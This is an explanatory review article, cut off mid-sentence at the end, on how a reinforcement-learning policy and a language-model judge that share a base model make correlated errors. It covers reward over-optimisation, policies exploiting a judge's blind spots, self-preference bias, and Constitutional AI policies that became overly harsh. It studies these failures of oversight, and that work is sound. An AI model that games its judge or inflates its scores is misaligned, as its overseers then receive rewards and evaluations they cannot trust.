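# Correlated errors when a reinforcement learning policy and its language-model judge share a base model

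## How a language model becomes the reward for another, and what it means to share a base model

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a short program that checks the final number or runs tests. No such program can grade summaries, advice or most open questions, so developers often use a second language model instead. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model whose verdict or score serves as the reward is called the judge.

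Policy and judge are often close relatives. In a baseline that *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes for comparison, the policy starts out as Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series, and the judge is a frozen copy of the same model. The judge reads one answer at a time. If its output parses as "Yes" the answer earns a reward of 1, otherwise 0, and the correct annotations in the dataset play no part. So a model writes an answer, a copy of its own base model grades it, and the grade changes the first model's weights. (The base model of a policy or a judge is the pretrained model from which developers made it by further training or prompting.)

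Suppose the policy and the judge share a base model that learned the wrong date for some event during pretraining. The policy tends to write the wrong date, the judge tends to accept it, and each time it does, the policy learns to write that date more often. A judge with different gaps in its knowledge might have caught the error. How often this happens and how much an unrelated judge would help are empirical questions. Many of the experiments directly relevant to them are from 2026 and use models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

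### The training loop

Each training step begins with a prompt from a dataset. The algorithm samples several answers from the current policy, and a fixed template combines the prompt, grading instructions, and either one answer or two answers to compare into the judge's input. The algorithm converts the judge's output into a numerical reward and uses it to update the policy's weights. The next step samples from the updated policy, while the judge usually stays frozen.

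A yes-or-no verdict is the crudest way to get the number. A finer one reads the judge's probabilities instead of its words, for instance the probability of "yes" as the next token. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, asked the judge for a rating from 1 to 10, took the probability it gave to each of the ten ratings, and computed the weighted score

$$s(y|x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

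for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, which they then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 7 and 8 thus yields 7.5 before rescaling.

These are prompted judges. The older approach uses a reward model, which developers fine-tune on preference data (pairs of answers with the better one labeled) to output a single number. When another language model wrote the labels, the reward model derives from language models through both its starting weights and its labels. Lee and colleagues describe training on such labels as a form of distillation. Neither kind of judge guarantees that its judgments are correct. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the word "verifier" for evaluators that do, such as proof checkers.

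Some judges are given a correct answer to compare with the policy's, but a reference-free judge is given only the question and the policy's answer. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that reference-free judges have difficulty assessing correctness when they cannot answer the question themselves. Sharing a base model matters most for these judges, because a judge made from the same weights as the policy may be unable to answer the questions that the policy cannot.

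### Best-of-n, DPO and GRPO

Best-of-$n$ selection does not change the policy's weights. The policy writes $n$ answers, and selection keeps the one the judge scores highest. Researchers like this method because $n$ determines exactly how strongly the answers are optimized for the judge's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$ for the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another) between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones. This gives about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

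Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does change the weights, but it needs only pairs. It starts from a known result: if training maximises a reward $r$ while a penalty of strength $\beta$ holds the policy near a reference model, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, one can turn this round and express the reward through the policy's own probabilities. The one awkward term depends on the question alone, so it cancels when two answers to the same question meet. What remains is a loss on the winning answer $y_w$ and the losing answer $y_l$:

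$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the winner gains probability relative to the loser. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a way to do without reinforcement learning. But when a judge chooses the winners over repeated rounds, the method puts the same kind of pressure on the policy to exploit the judge's errors as reinforcement learning does.

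Group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and appears in most of the recent experiments. For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, the judge scores them all, and each answer receives a standardised advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ gets this value as its advantage. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. Training also limits the size of each update and penalizes drift from a reference model.

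Under this formula, adding the same amount to every score in a group changes nothing, so a judge's general generosity on a numerical scale has no effect, and only its ranking and spacing of the answers matter. With yes-or-no rewards, if the judge accepts a share $p$ of the group, each accepted answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1.73 when the judge accepts two of eight answers and 2.65 when it accepts one. The advantage grows as acceptances become rarer, so on a question that the policy nearly always gets wrong, a single flawed answer that the judge accepts produces a large step in the wrong direction. If the judge gives all eight answers the same score, the policy learns nothing from the group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tracks the share of such groups as one measure of a judge's usefulness.

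### Who judged whom, from 2022 to 2026

AI feedback began as a cheap substitute for human preference labels and later spread to rewards based on written rubrics, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The best-known early case is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic. A model already trained with human feedback to be helpful answered harmful requests, then criticised and revised its answers. A pretrained model trained on those revisions became the policy. A feedback model, typically a plain pretrained language model, was given pairs of the policy's answers with one of 16 written principles, and its probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" became the preference labels. A preference model was trained on 182,831 of these comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and its score was the reward.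 With too much training, the policy became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

Lee and colleagues, at Google, varied how closely the judge was related to the policy. The policy was always PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of three sizes of PaLM 2. When the largest size supplied the preferences, human raters chose the trained policy's summaries over the untrained baseline's 71% of the time. When PaLM 2 XS supplied them, the figure was 68%. The difference was not statistically significant, even though the small judge agreed with human preferences in only 62.7% of cases, against 78.0% for the large one. In a test on helpful dialogue, the exact checkpoint from which the policy started rated its answers directly, and human raters preferred the result 66% of the time. A model can evidently improve by training against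 a copy of itself. But the measure was which text people preferred, so an error that the raters failed to notice would have counted as an improvement.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses one model as both policy and judge, so the judge changes during training. Meta's Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them on a five-point scale. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for DPO, and the updated model wrote and scored the answers in the next round. Over three iterations, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following test graded by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, and Yuan and colleagues took this as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. We would expect this result if the judge shares the policy's gaps, though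 seed data from general conversation could also explain it. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports the same weakness in mathematics and tries to address it by having the model judge individual reasoning steps. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) had already warned that using one model for both roles makes it harder to ensure accurate rewards.

Some researchers still use a judge from the same model family as the policy. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5-9B policy for conversations with dementia patients, using a frozen 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as the judge. They switched to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for the final evaluation, expressly to rule out stylistic effects within the Qwen family. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) pairs a Gemini 2.5 Flash policy with a deliberately weaker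 judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

### Degrees of relatedness

In this literature, "same model" can refer to several different situations. Models belong to the same family if one developer releases them under one name, and they share a lineage if they descend from the same trained weights. Two sizes of Qwen belong to one family but may have no weights in common.

| Judge's relation to the policy | What the two have in common | Example |
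|---|---|---|
| The same weights | Everything, including what training has just changed | Llama 2 70B scoring its own answers (Yuan and colleagues) |
| An earlier frozen copy | The starting weights, from which the policy drifts away | PaLM 2 XS rating helpful dialogue (Lee and colleagues) |
| Another fine-tune of one base | Pretraining, but not the later training | Reward model from DeepSeekMath-Base 7B, policy from DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B (*DeepSeekMath*) |
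| Another size in one family | The developer and probably much of the data and method | Qwen3.5-397B judging Qwen3.5-9B (Song and colleagues) |
| One trained on the other's outputs | Text or labels, whatever the family | A variant in which the helpful model that wrote the policy's training text also labelled its answers (Bai and colleagues) |
| An unrelated family | Perhaps overlapping web text | GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, as judge in a study with Qwen policies (*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*) |

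The rows can overlap. The helpful model in the Constitutional AI example was also fine-tuned from a pretrained model in the same series as the policy.

Published studies often mix these relations, or change one of them together with something else. The two training judges in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, differ in both family and size, so a difference between them could come from either. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) acknowledges that its only judge smaller than the policy is a poor test of what a weaker judge does, because it comes from another family and solves the problems about as well as the policy. The label "self-improvement" doesn't show which model judged which, since Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, apply it even when outside teachers, critics or reward models take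 part, provided the loop runs without people. Only the checkpoint names settle that. Relatedness can also affect scores through self-preference, in which a judge rates its own text higher than the quality warrants, which is different from failing to see a mistake.

### Judge errors and over-optimisation

Counting a judge's errors requires a gold label, a check of correctness that the judge never sees, such as an exact match with the known answer or a unit test. A false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A false rejection is a right answer that it rejects. If 60 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 54 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, its false-positive rate is 30% and it has made 6 false rejections. It accepts 66 answers when only 60 are right, so the judge-truth gap is 6 points. With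 12 false rejections instead of 6, the gap would be zero, although 24 of the 100 verdicts would be wrong.

Training against an imperfect score can raise the score while the quality behind it falls. This is reward over-optimisation, and the classic measurement is from 2022. Human labels were too expensive for Gao and colleagues, so they let a 6-billion-parameter reward model stand in for the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from those labels. Best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning then pushed a policy of 1.2 billion parameters towards higher proxy scores. At first the gold score rose as well; later it peaked and declined. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, it followed

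$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ captures the early benefit and $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO) the growing cost of the proxy's faults. Under best-of-n the peak lies at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. Policy, proxies and gold model all came from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, however, so an error common to the gold model and its proxies would have passed for quality.

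*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In this analysis, the gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the useful KL budget by only about 2.3 units. The formula closely fitted experiments with Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter gold model built on Llama.

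Language-model judges show the same pattern. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B judges, and all the policies eventually earned very high rewards. When a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored them, the policies trained with judges that gave no reasoning fell to very low scores, while those trained with reasoning judges fell less. Here too, the "gold" score is another model's opinion, not a check of correctness. Ensembles of reward models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

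The simplest account of over-optimisation, which Gao and colleagues also discuss, treats the proxy score as the true score plus independent noise. If the two vary equally, half of any apparent gain is real, and under mild conditions on the noise the true score never falls. Their own curves did fall, so the account was incomplete even there. A common base model is a specific reason to doubt the independence. On a question $x$, the rate at which training rewards wrong answers is

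$$\sum_{y \text{ wrong}} \pi(y|x)\, J(y|x)$$

where $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$ and $J(y|x)$ the probability that the judge accepts it. A judge may have plenty of faults and do little damage if they concern answers the policy hardly ever writes. The sum grows when both factors are large for the same answers, which means that a false-positive rate measured on some other model's mistakes can be a poor guide to the reward that a given policy will collect for its own.

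## How often a policy and its judge make the same mistake

### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose a policy answers 100 questions and gets 70 of them right. Judge A accepts 56 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, while Judge B accepts 68 and 18. Each judge gives 80 correct verdicts, so they would tie on a leaderboard that ranks judges by accuracy.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
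| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 60% |
| False rejections | 14 | 2 |
| Judge-truth gap | −8 points | +16 points |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 90% | 79% |

Judge A mostly errs by withholding reward from right answers. Judge B rarely does that, but it rewards three times as many wrong answers as Judge A, and training would then make those answers more likely. Accuracy hides this difference because it combines both kinds of error. It also depends on how often the policy is right. If the policy improves to 90 right answers and each judge keeps its error rates, Judge B's accuracy rises to about 91% while Judge A's stays at 80%, even though Judge B still rewards 60% of the wrong answers.

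### Measures of joint error

The simplest measure of whether two error records go together is the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the two error rates and $e_{12}$ for the share of cases in which both err:

$$\phi = \frac{e_{12} - e_1 e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}$$

The policy above errs on 30 questions and each judge errs on 20, so we would expect the policy and a judge to both err on 6 by chance. The policy and Judge A both err on 6 ($\phi = 0$), while the policy and Judge B both err on 18 ($\phi = 0.65$).

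A high phi can also come from a lenient judge that shares nothing with the policy. A judge that accepted every answer would err exactly when the policy did, giving a phi of 1 whatever model it was built on. Distinguishing a lenient judge from one that shares the policy's blind spots also requires measuring its false-positive rate on another model's mistakes.

Researchers more often give both models the same multiple-choice test and compare their answers, because the data already exist. Phi then has another weakness, which is that it ignores which wrong answer each model chose. Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 four-option questions right, and 20 of the questions they get wrong are the same. Phi is 0.52. If they pick the same wrong option on 15 of those 20, they agree on 75% of the questions both get wrong, compared with 33% if they picked wrong options at random. If one model graded the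 other by its own answers, it would accept 15 of the other's 30 mistakes, a false-positive rate of 50%. If they had picked the same wrong option only 7 times, phi would still be 0.52, but the false-positive rate would be 23%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that keeps this information, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), written $\kappa_p$:

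$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, $O(x)$ the options for question $x$, $p_j(o)$ the probability model $j$ gives to option $o$, and $\bar p_j$ the average probability it gives to the correct option. The observed term is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each samples from its own probabilities. The expected term is the same chance for two independent models with the same accuracies as these two, but with errors spread evenly over the wrong options. A value of 0 therefore means no more agreement than accuracy alone would produce, and 1 is the maximum.

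The subtraction corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions on average because both are right. The measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and it uses probabilities, so a 51–49 split and a 49–51 split count as nearly the same response. In the example above, if each model puts all its probability on one option, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.52. With 15 shared wrong answers, $\kappa_p$ is 0.48, and with 7 it is 0.31.

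The formula doesn't correct for differences in question difficulty or for wrong options that tempt almost any reader, so both show up as similarity between the models. It also needs a fixed set of answers to compare, which most of the text that a language-model judge grades in training doesn't have.

### How alike the errors of different models are

Most pairs of models make the same mistakes far more often than would happen by chance, even when the models come from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using two public leaderboards, whose models are mostly from 2024 or earlier. The data included 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options, from the model repository Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions from Stanford's HELM. When both models in a pair were wrong, they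 chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM, compared with about 13% and 33% if they had picked wrong options at random.

Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to find which pairs of models agreed most. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate and a shared architecture another 7.6, from a starting level of about 40%. Models of similar size also agreed more. On HELM, which includes proprietary models whose architecture is often secret, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Two HELM models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy chose the same wrong answer about 14 points more often than two average ones, compared with 5 points on Hugging Face. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the effect of a shared developer was about 0.02 on a correlation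 of 0.65, too small to distinguish from zero.

So on these averages, switching to another developer's model would remove only a modest part of the overlap. The averages may understate the effect of a shared base, because some of these related pairs don't share weights. One pair on HELM was more closely related, because Meta built a 90-billion-parameter Llama vision model on a 70-billion-parameter text model. Those two chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both erred. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so 99.9% of the time, though no relationship between them has been publicly stated, which suggests that models can be related even when their names don't show it.

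Kim and colleagues used the same data to test one model's answers as the answer key for another, with each developer's most accurate model as the judge. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Both effects follow from the arithmetic, since judged accuracy minus true accuracy equals the share of questions on which both models give the same wrong answer, minus the share that the graded model gets right and the judge gets wrong. A policy that becomes more accurate than such a judge would begin to lose reward for correct answers.

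Goel and colleagues, who also found that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, measured how the overlap changes as models improve. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so that fine-tunes of one another would not inflate the result. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, the average $\kappa_p$ rose clearly with accuracy. Since $\kappa_p$ already discounts the agreement that comes from being right more often, this rise means that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

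This agrees with the accuracy effect in the regression, but the two results are not fully independent because both use data from the same leaderboard. Neither includes any model from 2026. If the trend has continued, using a judge from another family protects less against shared mistakes for a strong policy than it did for a weak one.

### Checking its own answers, its family's and other families'

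Two models that give the same wrong answer on a test might still notice the error in another model's solution. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this directly with nine benchmarks and 37 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model solved the problems and also graded solutions. When grading, it read the question and the solution, reasoned in writing, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". This resembles a reference-free judge in reinforcement learning, except that no policy learned from the verdicts.

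Lu and colleagues' main measure is verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. It estimates how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept trying until the grader accepted an answer. In the opening example, Judge A has a gain of 20 points and Judge B has a gain of 9. Across 144 pairs of solver and grader, the predicted gain tracked the improvement they measured when they let the solver make up to ten attempts.

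Among the 21 models that had gone through post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or reasoner), those that were better at solving problems were also more accurate graders overall. However, they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. The Qwen3 models and the DeepSeek reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking their family's, and most from checking other families'.

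Graders also accepted more wrong answers when the solver's written solutions were more similar to their own. Lu and colleagues measured this similarity for 12 of the models by turning the solutions into embeddings (numerical summaries of text) and comparing each solver's with the grader's. The pattern held both within model families and between them, and it also appeared when they instead used the probability that the grader assigned to the solver's text.

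This is some of the most relevant evidence, but it does not isolate the effect of a shared base model. The four models in the DeepSeek family are Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1. The study also counts a pretrained model and its post-trained version as different families. Some of its cross-family pairs therefore share a base model, while some of its within-family pairs are models of different sizes that may share no weights.

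A second problem is that stronger models make subtler mistakes. A strong model checking its own work therefore has harder errors to find, whereas one checking models from other families also sees many obvious errors from weak solvers. Some of the rise in false acceptances would probably appear even if the judge and solver were unrelated. Lu and colleagues offer a related explanation for the small gains. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If a solver has already checked its work, the remaining mistakes are ones it missed, and a judge made from the same model then has to find them.

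Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school or competition mathematics than for commonsense, social science and specialist science questions. Someone who can't solve a Sudoku can still check a completed grid, whereas checking a factual claim usually takes the same knowledge as making it.

### Judges that cannot answer the question

In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues measured how much worse judges grade answers to questions they would get wrong themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three human annotators graded every answer. Five of the models then served as judges, so the human grades of their own answers showed which questions each judge could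 answer correctly.

The table gives the agreement (Cohen's kappa) between the judge and humans when the judge graded one answer at a time, as in the simplest reward set-up. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly, no reference | Questions it answered wrongly, no reference | Questions it answered wrongly, with a human-written reference |
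|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

The last column shows that the judges graded reasonably well even on questions they had failed, as long as they had a correct answer to compare against. This suggests that their difficulty came from not having the answer rather than from the questions being hard to grade. Some of these values are quite uncertain (about ±0.14 for GPT-4o on the questions it failed), and the models are from 2024, so the overall pattern is more informative than any single value.

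Letting the judge write its own reference first did not solve the problem. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two answers and used its own answer as the reference, its agreement with the experts was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. Without any reference, its agreement on those other questions was 0.30, which suggests that a wrong reference can make a judge's verdicts worse. The correctness of a reference mattered more than its source, since GPT-4o answers that humans had verified worked nearly as well as human-written ones.

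Krumdick and colleagues also found that, with every type of reference they tried, judges on average had a higher false-positive rate on their own answers than on other models' answers. A judge made from the policy's own model is therefore least informative on the questions that both get wrong. An unrelated judge of similar ability would also miss some of these questions, and the leaderboard data suggest it would often choose the same wrong answer.

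### Possible causes

Shared weights are only one possible reason that a policy and its judge make the same mistake. The two models may also share pretraining text or fine-tuning data, or the questions may be hard for every model.

Differences in question difficulty alone can produce a sizeable correlation. If two unrelated models each get 95% of the easy half of a test right and 45% of the hard half, with independent errors on any given question, both are 70% accurate overall. They are both wrong on about 15% of questions instead of the 9% expected by chance, and the correlation between their errors (phi) is 0.30. Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained their trend and found similarity only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole trend. However, Kim and colleagues point out that existing measures treat all wrong answers alike,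 even though some are closer to the truth and better models may be more likely to choose them.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of correlated errors between judges that share weights. Li and Hai collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 models on four kinds of item: mathematical solutions, short programs, claims to be checked against evidence, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They assumed that each vote depended on whether a hidden, normally distributed score passed a cut-off, and estimated the correlation between two judges' scores separately for good and bad items. When they sampled the same model several times, the median correlation was 1.00 (the mean was 0.84). For openly available models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.58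 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones.

These hidden correlations are larger than the phi coefficients for the same votes would be. Even so, at a hidden correlation of 0.6, two judges that each accept 20% of bad answers would both accept the same bad answer about 10% of the time, compared with 4% if they were independent. A panel of such judges is therefore equivalent to a smaller number of independent judges.

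Judges with identical weights thus make almost entirely the same errors, and judges from different families still share many. The effect of sharing a family but not weights is less clear. After adjusting for capability and task, Li and Hai could not distinguish this effect from zero on bad items. This is evidence against a large effect, though they could have missed a modest one. They also compared judges with each other, rather than a judge with a policy. The wrong solutions and programs in their tests contained planted faults, so the judges were not reading mistakes made by a model from their own family. Two judges from the same family may share no unusual weakness for planted errors and still both overlook the errors that models in their family tend to make.

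Overlapping pretraining text may explain some of the agreement between unrelated model families, since developers draw on much the same web. Nobody has measured how much of the agreement in these data it explains, and developers seldom publish enough about their training sets to make that possible. Models from the same developer usually share both pretraining text and fine-tuning data, so the developer effect in the leaderboard regression cannot be used to separate the two.

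The evidence on fine-tuning is somewhat better. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend towards similar errors among instruction-tuned models. Their preliminary look at Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer, suggested that changing the architecture is not enough to restore diversity. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training, which holds pretraining fixed. Post-training made the models accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from checking themselves, but it made them more useful as checkers for other model families. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have an effect separate from that of pretraining, although the post-trained models also solved many more problems, and their remaining mistakes may have been harder to detect.

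A crossed comparison can remove some of these confusions. Let $f(J,P)$ be the false-positive rate of a judge made from model $J$ on the mistakes of a policy made from model $P$. For two models A and B, compute

$$\frac{f(A,A) + f(B,B) - f(A,B) - f(B,A)}{2}$$

Suppose judge A and policy A come from one model, and judge B and policy B come from another. Judge A accepts 50% of policy A's mistakes and 35% of policy B's, while judge B accepts 30% of policy A's and 40% of policy B's. Acceptance of the judge's own model's mistakes is 15 points higher for judge A and 10 points higher for judge B, an average of 12.5 points. If the effects of judge and policy simply add, neither a judge's general leniency nor the difficulty of a policy's mistakes changes this average. The average still combines the effects of shared weights, pretraining and fine-tuning. Repeating the comparison with two fine-tunes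 of one base, and then with two sizes from one family, would begin to separate them.

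## Whether judges favour their own text and that of their relatives

Self-preference occurs when a judge overrates its own text. It is hard to distinguish from a shared blind spot, because a judge will pick its own flawed answer whether it misses the error or favours the phrasing.

In most studies, a model answers a question and then judges whether its own answer or another model's is better, without being told which model wrote which. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so careful studies run each comparison in both orders.

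### Raw win rates

Early work relied on the simplest measure, the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that the better a model was at distinguishing its own news summaries from those written by people or other models, the more strongly it preferred its own. This suggested that judges recognise their own text and reward it.

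A model whose answers are better in 70% of comparisons should pick them 70% of the time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models' preference for their own answers reflects better answers, using tasks where a program can check who was right: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. Judges that were more accurate on a task tended to prefer their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own MATH500 answer and only one of the two answers was right, its own was right 97% of the time.

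So a high raw win rate mostly shows that a model is good at the task.

### Comparing the judge with a gold verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore subtracted an estimate of what an impartial grader would decide. Let $\delta$ be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and the other model's, and $b$ the judge's bias towards its own. Their DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is

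$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ again maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the average runs over questions. In practice, this is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate that a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 gives the same answers. The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons.

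The subtraction can change which judges appear to favour their own text. On AlpacaEval, the panel preferred Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 54.5% of the time. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, so it underrated them by 2.2 points. Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so it overrated its own by 4.5 points. Without the panel's figure, both judges would seem to lean slightly towards themselves, because each preferred its own answers more often than the other judge did.

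The DBG score fell steeply as judges got larger. When Qwen2.5 models judged their own answers against those of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the 0.5-billion-parameter version scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion one scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger judges are less biased, but judges that picked at random would produce the same pattern. If a weak model's answers deserve to win 8% of comparisons and it picks them half the time by chance, its DBG score is 42 points even though it has no preference for them.

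The score can also hide bias, because it is a net figure. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons that the judge's answer deserves to win, $m$ the probability that the judge picks it in those cases, and $u$ the probability that the judge picks it when it deserves to lose. Then

$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,u - a\,(1-m)$$

If a judge's own answers deserve to win half the time, and it wrongly picks them in 30% of the cases where they should lose and wrongly rejects them in 30% of the cases where they should win, the two kinds of error cancel out and its bias is zero. Reinforcement learning would still reward the answers it wrongly picked.

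Human votes can replace the panel, but they bring a different problem. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply, and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 0.52 was the largest among the eight models tested, three of which had negative differences.

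Noisy votes could produce a difference of this size even with a perfect judge. Suppose GPT-4's reply is really better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and voters pick the worse reply in one pair in ten. They prefer the other model's reply in 140 pairs, but it is better in only 45 of them. A perfect judge would agree with the voters in 32% of those 140 pairs and in 99% of the other 860, a difference of 0.67. The figure for GPT-4 therefore does not establish that it favoured its own text.

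### A control for questions the judge cannot answer

The worst error a judge can make when its verdicts are used as a reward is to pick its own wrong answer over another model's right one. Chen, Wei and colleagues called the rate at which this happens harmful self-preference. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they did make one, they were more likely to prefer it to the right answer. The rate reached 86% for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU.

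That need not be a preference for their own text. As Krumdick and colleagues found, judges grade poorly on questions they would get wrong themselves, and every question in this measure is one that the judge got wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They kept the question and the better answer the same, but replaced the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. The effect of authorship is then

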